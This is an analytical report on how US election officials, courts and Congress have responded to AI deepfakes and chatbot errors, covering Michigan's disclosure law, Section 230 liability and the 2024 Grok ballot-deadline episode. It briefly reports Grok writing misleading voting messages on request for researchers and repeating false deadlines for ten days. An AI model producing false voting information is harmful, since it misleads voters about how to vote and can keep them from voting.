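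A federal court accepted much of this argument in *Kohls v. Bonta*. California had banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and required parody to carry a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. The required label was so large that it would have filled his video's whole screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, finding that it restricted far more speech than necessary and that the state could rely on counter-speech. He left in place a labeling requirement for audio-only material, but in August 2025 he ruled that the law was unconstitutional. In January 2025 another federal judge declined on procedural grounds to block Minnesota's deepfake ban, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

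Defenders of Michigan's law can point to differences. It has a shorter window, requires proof of intent and a likely effect on voters, and allows any deepfake with a proper disclaimer. Klobuchar likewise told the March hearing that her bills stayed within the Constitution and allowed for satire. These limits improve the laws' chances in court, but a judge could still find that counter-speech would be enough.

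Counter-speech is much less effective against Benson's precinct example. A candidate can go on television to denounce a deepfake, but a clerk may not learn of a false text before the polls close. There is also more legal support for a ban here. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Congress could therefore have considered a simple ban on knowingly lying about when, where or how to vote, with or without AI. Barack Obama introduced a bill of this kind as a senator in 2007. Such a ban would have fitted Benson's warning better than the bill she asked for, and would probably have been easier to defend.

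### What happened in Congress

The Senate Rules Committee approved all three of Klobuchar's AI bills on May 15, 2024. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group that supported them, reported that the Preparing bill passed unanimously and the other two passed 9 to 2. Bill Sponsor's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024) lists the last action on that bill, which called for voluntary guidelines, as its placement on the Senate calendar the same day. None of the three got a vote in the full Senate, and all of them lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

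Klobuchar reintroduced the guidelines bill with Susan Collins and Mark Kelly, according to her office's *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, and the Protect Elections bill was also reintroduced in 2025. The Federal Election Commission considered a rule on deepfakes in campaign ads but decided in September 2024 not to write one. It said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used.

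States filled part of the gap. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reported that around 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, and described the result as a patchwork. Some in Washington wanted to limit state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on them, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order itself did not repeal any state laws.

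Michigan's disclosure rule also faces what the law firm Elias Law Group called "material questions" about whether the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides it in federal races. If it does, only the federal government can require labels on ads for Congress or the presidency. This is a better argument for acting at both levels than Benson's, which was that a federal law would leave gaps.

### Michigan's laws in the 2026 campaign

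The 2026 campaign was the first big test of how Michigan's laws handle widespread AI advertising. In June, Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, released a video that showed him driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. At the end, an AI version of Attorney General Dana Nessel told viewers that Michigan law required her to say that the video was AI-made. Hermani (2026) reported in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that the ad shocked some viewers. Anyone who watched to the end would know from the disclaimer that the scene wasn't real, but Nesbitt had also made the disclaimer part of the joke. Another Republican, Perry Johnson, ran a six-minute AI-generated ad in which he dodged punches from his rival John James.

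By mid-July, AI-generated ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan. Penelope Tsernoglou, the Democratic state representative who sponsored the legislation, told Hermani that AI was moving "so very rapidly" that the state had to protect people from its misuse.

A single complaint could mean that most advertisers were obeying the law, that people did not recognize unlabeled AI, or that they did not think a $250 fine worth pursuing. Widespread compliance is harder to assume because Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press in late September that ads still lacked disclosures despite state laws. But around 29 states have such laws, so the report does not show how well advertisers complied in Michigan.

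Enforcement also depends on finding the advertiser. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* describes a complaint about a Michigan Values PAC ad in the race for the state's 7th Congressional District. When Michigan Advance called the number listed for the PAC's treasurer, it reached an operator at a consulting firm in Washington, D.C., and left a voicemail.

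## Platform responsibility and the views of other secretaries of state

Michigan penalizes the person who makes or pays for a deceptive message, but that person may be abroad or hard to identify. The companies whose software generates such messages and whose platforms carry them are much easier to find. In her November 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Benson argued that these companies should bear more responsibility than they did, partly on the basis of an interpretation of federal law.

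### Section 230 and a company's own AI

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a user falsely writes on Facebook that a precinct has closed, a voter who believes it cannot sue Meta as the publisher. Benson accepted that protection, but she asked senators to make sure companies were "under no illusion" that it also covered harmful content from their own AI models. She presented it as settled law that Section 230 did not cover such content. Seven weeks later, the Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that courts had not yet decided the question.

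The wording of the law favors her. It protects a company only for information that somebody else provided, not for material the company helped create or develop. Many courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, for example, a federal appeals court protected the site for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. A chatbot that makes up a ballot deadline looks more like those search tools, because no user supplied the false part.

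The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what people give it, since it learned from text that others wrote and produces nothing until a user types a request. Courts have protected search engines for the snippets they display and the search terms they suggest, and predicting the next word of an answer resembles completing a search phrase. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) took this side, while acknowledging that the law's co-authors disagreed. The comparison works for a chatbot that summarizes a web page but is weak for one that invents a fact. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that usually defends Section 230, makes a similar distinction. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) would protect a company whose AI gathers existing information, even defamatory information, but not one whose AI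 fabricates harmful content.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled on the point. A federal judge in California came close to Benson's view in March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes the case, *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors said that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to produce fraudulent ads for a Chinese penny stock. The judge refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230, writing that the scammers had supplied the idea but the language was "still the creation of Meta." On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit that blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading such ads, because the scammers alone had made the content.

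*Bouck* is one trial judge's decision at an early stage, and it does not bind other courts. The judge dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred it. Higher courts may also take longer to settle the question now, because a federal appeals court decided in August that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Benson was probably right about text that a model invents, but in 2023 she was predicting what courts would decide.

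Even if courts agree with her, voters may gain little. A company without the shield is liable only if someone has a valid legal claim against it, and most claims over chatbots' false statements have been for defamation. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over a chatbot that had allegedly linked him to sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A wrong ballot deadline isn't defamatory, so a voter who stayed home because of one would probably have to sue for negligence and prove that the chatbot was the reason. Warnings to users may also protect the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a 2025 Georgia case that OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would have taken its answer as fact.

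Benson's example of the social media post about a flooded polling place is harder still, because a user asks for the lie. EFF considers content produced by both a person and a machine a gray area. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal scholar Jess Miers says it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That seems fair, but her argument would do little to protect a company whose chatbot writes such messages on request, as Grok did for the Brennan Center's researchers.

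Congress could have settled the matter by passing a bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230 immunity from claims about generative AI, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. It never became law, and Benson's statement did not mention it. EFF would rather leave the question to the courts because it thinks Congress would struggle to write a good rule before judges have decided some cases.

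Section 230 remains a strong defense for platforms when users make the fakes. California passed a law requiring large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, and Musk's company X joined a suit against it. Judge John Mendez ruled that the law violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X made the same argument against Minnesota's deepfake law and lost, but only because it had not shown that it was likely to break that law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the ruling left X's free-speech claim undecided.

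### Languages and WhatsApp

Benson's other demands on the companies did not depend on the courts. She told senators to accept nothing less than "unequivocal commitments" that platforms' safety tools worked equally well in every language. Meta's *Our approach to elections* lists nearly 100 fact-checking partners working in 60 languages and about 40,000 people in safety and security, but these figures don't show how well its tools work in each language. To show that, a platform would have to publish, for each language, how much false voting information it missed and how long it took to remove the rest.

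She also wanted senators to ask Meta why its voter-suppression policies did not extend to WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Meta's *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet* says the company enforces its rules on voter interference and false voting information on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but does not list WhatsApp. WhatsApp's reason, given in Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Responds to Our Elections Questions*, is that it cannot read personal messages because it encrypts them. It limits forwarding instead. Since 2020, it has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once the message has passed through at least five forwards. WhatsApp said this cut the number of such messages by more than 70%.

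A forwarding limit is a good answer for private chats and works in every language, but it slows only copies of the same message. Someone using AI can write a new version for each group, and none of them will count as a forward.

Encryption also does not explain WhatsApp's treatment of Channels, its tool for broadcasting to followers, which is not end-to-end encrypted by default. In 2024 some Democrats in Congress wanted election rules for Channels. *Politico Laments That WhatsApp Isn't Specifically Targeting Election Speech For Censorship* (2024), in the conservative outlet The Federalist, called this censorship and said that "election misinformation" often means information "that's inconvenient for Democrats." The objection has some force when a platform has to judge a disputed claim about fraud, but much less when a post gives the wrong election day, because anyone can look up the date.

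### Grok and the ballot deadlines

A chatbot's mistake gave the companies a real test in July 2024. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the race on July 21, posts were circulating in which Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, said that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. A missed deadline would have kept the Democrats from putting a new presidential candidate on the ballot in those states, but all nine still allowed changes.

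Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it came with a notice to verify its answers. But users copied the claim into posts on X and elsewhere that reached millions of people. Grok kept repeating the claim until July 31.

Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, wrote to Musk on August 5. Benson signed the letter with Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania and Steve Hobbs of Washington. The signatories conceded that any chatbot will make errors, but they wanted X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). OpenAI had already agreed to do this with ChatGPT.

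X changed Grok within three weeks. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reports that Grok began its answers to election questions by directing people to Vote.gov, a federal government site. The secretaries had requested a different site, but they called both sites trustworthy and thanked X.

The letter probably led to the link, but not to the correction, which came five days before it. That was a useful result for a letter that carried no legal threat, but a small one, because Grok still answered the question itself and a voter could read the official address and then a wrong deadline below it. The change also did not seem to affect Grok's ability to make misleading pictures, and users were flooding X with fake images of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

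Benson's reading of Section 230 would have helped only a little here. It might have exposed X to lawsuits over the sentence Grok wrote, but most people seem to have seen the claim in users' posts, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability for those. Correcting the claim quickly would have done more good than a lawsuit, but X took ten days to do so.

### The dispute with Musk over voter rolls

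Benson and Musk clashed publicly that October over voter registration, not AI. Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, shared a claim on X that Michigan had more registered voters than eligible citizens. The Hill's *Michigan secretary of state pushes back against Musk's voter registration claims* (2024) covers the three-day argument. Benson accused him of "spreading dangerous disinformation." She said the state had 7.2 million active registered voters and 7.9 million citizens of voting age, and that Musk's number included 1.2 million inactive records awaiting removal. Musk replied that she was "blatantly lying to the public."

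Benson's figures add up to about 8.4 million records, so the list did have more records than there were eligible citizens. But the inactive records were awaiting cancellation under the federal rules and are not evidence of extra votes. Musk left that out, which made an ordinary delay look like fraud.

Two months before the quarrel, Benson and her colleagues had relied on the goodwill of Musk's company to get better information to voters. Now Musk himself was spreading a misleading claim about Michigan's elections, and no change to a chatbot would have stopped him.

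### What the other secretaries wanted

Simon (2023) warned the Senate Rules Committee of chatbot errors ten months before the Grok affair. In *AI and the Future of our Elections*, he said a computer scientist had asked ChatGPT about Minnesota election law and received several wrong answers. He said AI was "not a threat to American democracy in and of itself" but an "amplifier of existing threats." He recalled a paper leaflet from at least 20 years earlier that told residents of one neighborhood that people with last names from A to L would vote on Tuesday and everyone else on Wednesday. AI could now put the same lie in a convincing email or deepfake.

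Benson also thought AI would amplify old tactics, so she and Simon differed mainly in how alarmed they were. Simon ended with "cautious optimism," saying that Americans had adapted to computers, the internet and social media. He also raised the "liar's dividend," a danger missing from Benson's list of five, in which people can dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake because deepfakes exist.

Simon supported the Protect Elections bill and said a federal approach would help because AI's effects would be national, although it is not obvious why AI needs its own law if it only amplifies old lies. Minnesota already had a law that fits his leaflet better. The 2023 law prohibits sending voters information that the sender knows to be false in order to stop them from voting. It applies to any means of transmission, so it covers leaflets as well as deepfakes.

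Adrian Fontes of Arizona put most of his effort into training. He had a deepfake made of himself speaking fluent German, which he does not know, and it appeared during a PBS interview. Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections* (2024) quotes him as calling generative AI "yet another tool in the arsenal of bad guys" and reports that he sees false information as the actual weapon. The German video illustrates Benson's point about language better than her testimony did, because viewers could see that neither the speaker nor the forger needed to know German.

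Fontes, Benson and Simon led a joint effort on AI with the NewDEAL Forum, a network of progressive state and local officials. In March 2024 NewDEAL published advice for election offices, including public information campaigns and plans for a rapid response to false reports. It also recommended that states require labels on certain AI-made campaign material. In April its Arizona poll found that only 41% of respondents knew anything about AI and elections. Benson said Michigan had run exercises like Arizona's for clerks, police and first responders. Election offices can run these exercises and follow NewDEAL's advice to them without waiting for Congress or a court.

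Hobbs was the bluntest about companies. Axios' *Washington and other states ask Musk to curb election misinformation on X* (2024) quotes his statement that owners of social media platforms must protect their audiences from false information, and that this "includes stopping their own AI mechanisms from generating it." No chatbot maker can promise that, and the letter he signed the same day asked for less. By signing the letter, Schmidt endorsed its view that X had a "responsibility" to give voters accurate guidance, but not any particular law.

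Wes Allen of Alabama, who testified beside Benson at the March 2024 hearing, spoke in his opening statement about paper ballots, photo identification and the accuracy of the voter rolls. He said a new state database had identified 109,709 Alabama voters who had probably moved away, and he wanted Congress to let him remove such voters sooner. Asked about cyber threats, he described working with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He did not mention AI in any of his spoken answers, according to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration.

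His request touches on Benson's worry about biased removals, which at least indirect evidence supports. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) cites a Wisconsin study in which list maintenance wrongly flagged Black voters more than twice as often as white voters. Brookings describes this as AI, but the flags came from matching government records. Software that did the same matching faster would not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

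### How far the split follows party lines

The secretaries seem to divide by party, though the evidence is limited. Benson, Simon, Fontes, Hobbs and Toulouse Oliver are Democrats, and Allen is a Republican. Grok's false list also named Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas, and WHYY's *Secretaries of state urge Elon Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) reports that their secretaries did not sign the letter. All four were Republicans, but this does not show that they disagreed with the letter, since Simon may never have asked them to sign. Schmidt, who did sign, is also a Republican, although a Democratic governor appointed him.

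The party divide is much weaker on deepfake laws. Hawley and other Republican senators backed the Protect Elections bill, and Alabama's Republican legislature passed its own law against deceptive election deepfakes in the spring of 2024. Senator Deb Fischer, also a Republican, was more cautious. She told Simon's hearing that the First Amendment "prohibits the government from policing protected speech" and that rushed rules could stifle innovation (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*).

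The secretaries' national association took an approach that both parties could support. Scott Schwab, the Republican secretary of state of Kansas, was its president when it began working with OpenAI. Its "Trusted Sources" project directs voters to their own election officials, without needing a new law or requiring anyone to remove a post.

The parties disagreed more sharply about whether officials should talk to platforms about users' posts. Republican attorneys general from Missouri and Louisiana had sued to restrict such contact by the federal government, arguing that it amounted to censorship. At the March 2024 hearing, Benson said that a lower court's ruling in their favor had made it "a lot more challenging to collaborate" with social media companies. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs that June, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because they had not shown standing to sue.

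On October 31, 2024, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, also publicly asked Musk and the heads of other platforms for help. He wanted them to take down a video of a man who claimed to be a Haitian immigrant voting in more than one Georgia county. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russian operatives the next day. Raffensperger's request to remove users' posts went further than anything Benson and her colleagues had requested in their letter about Grok.
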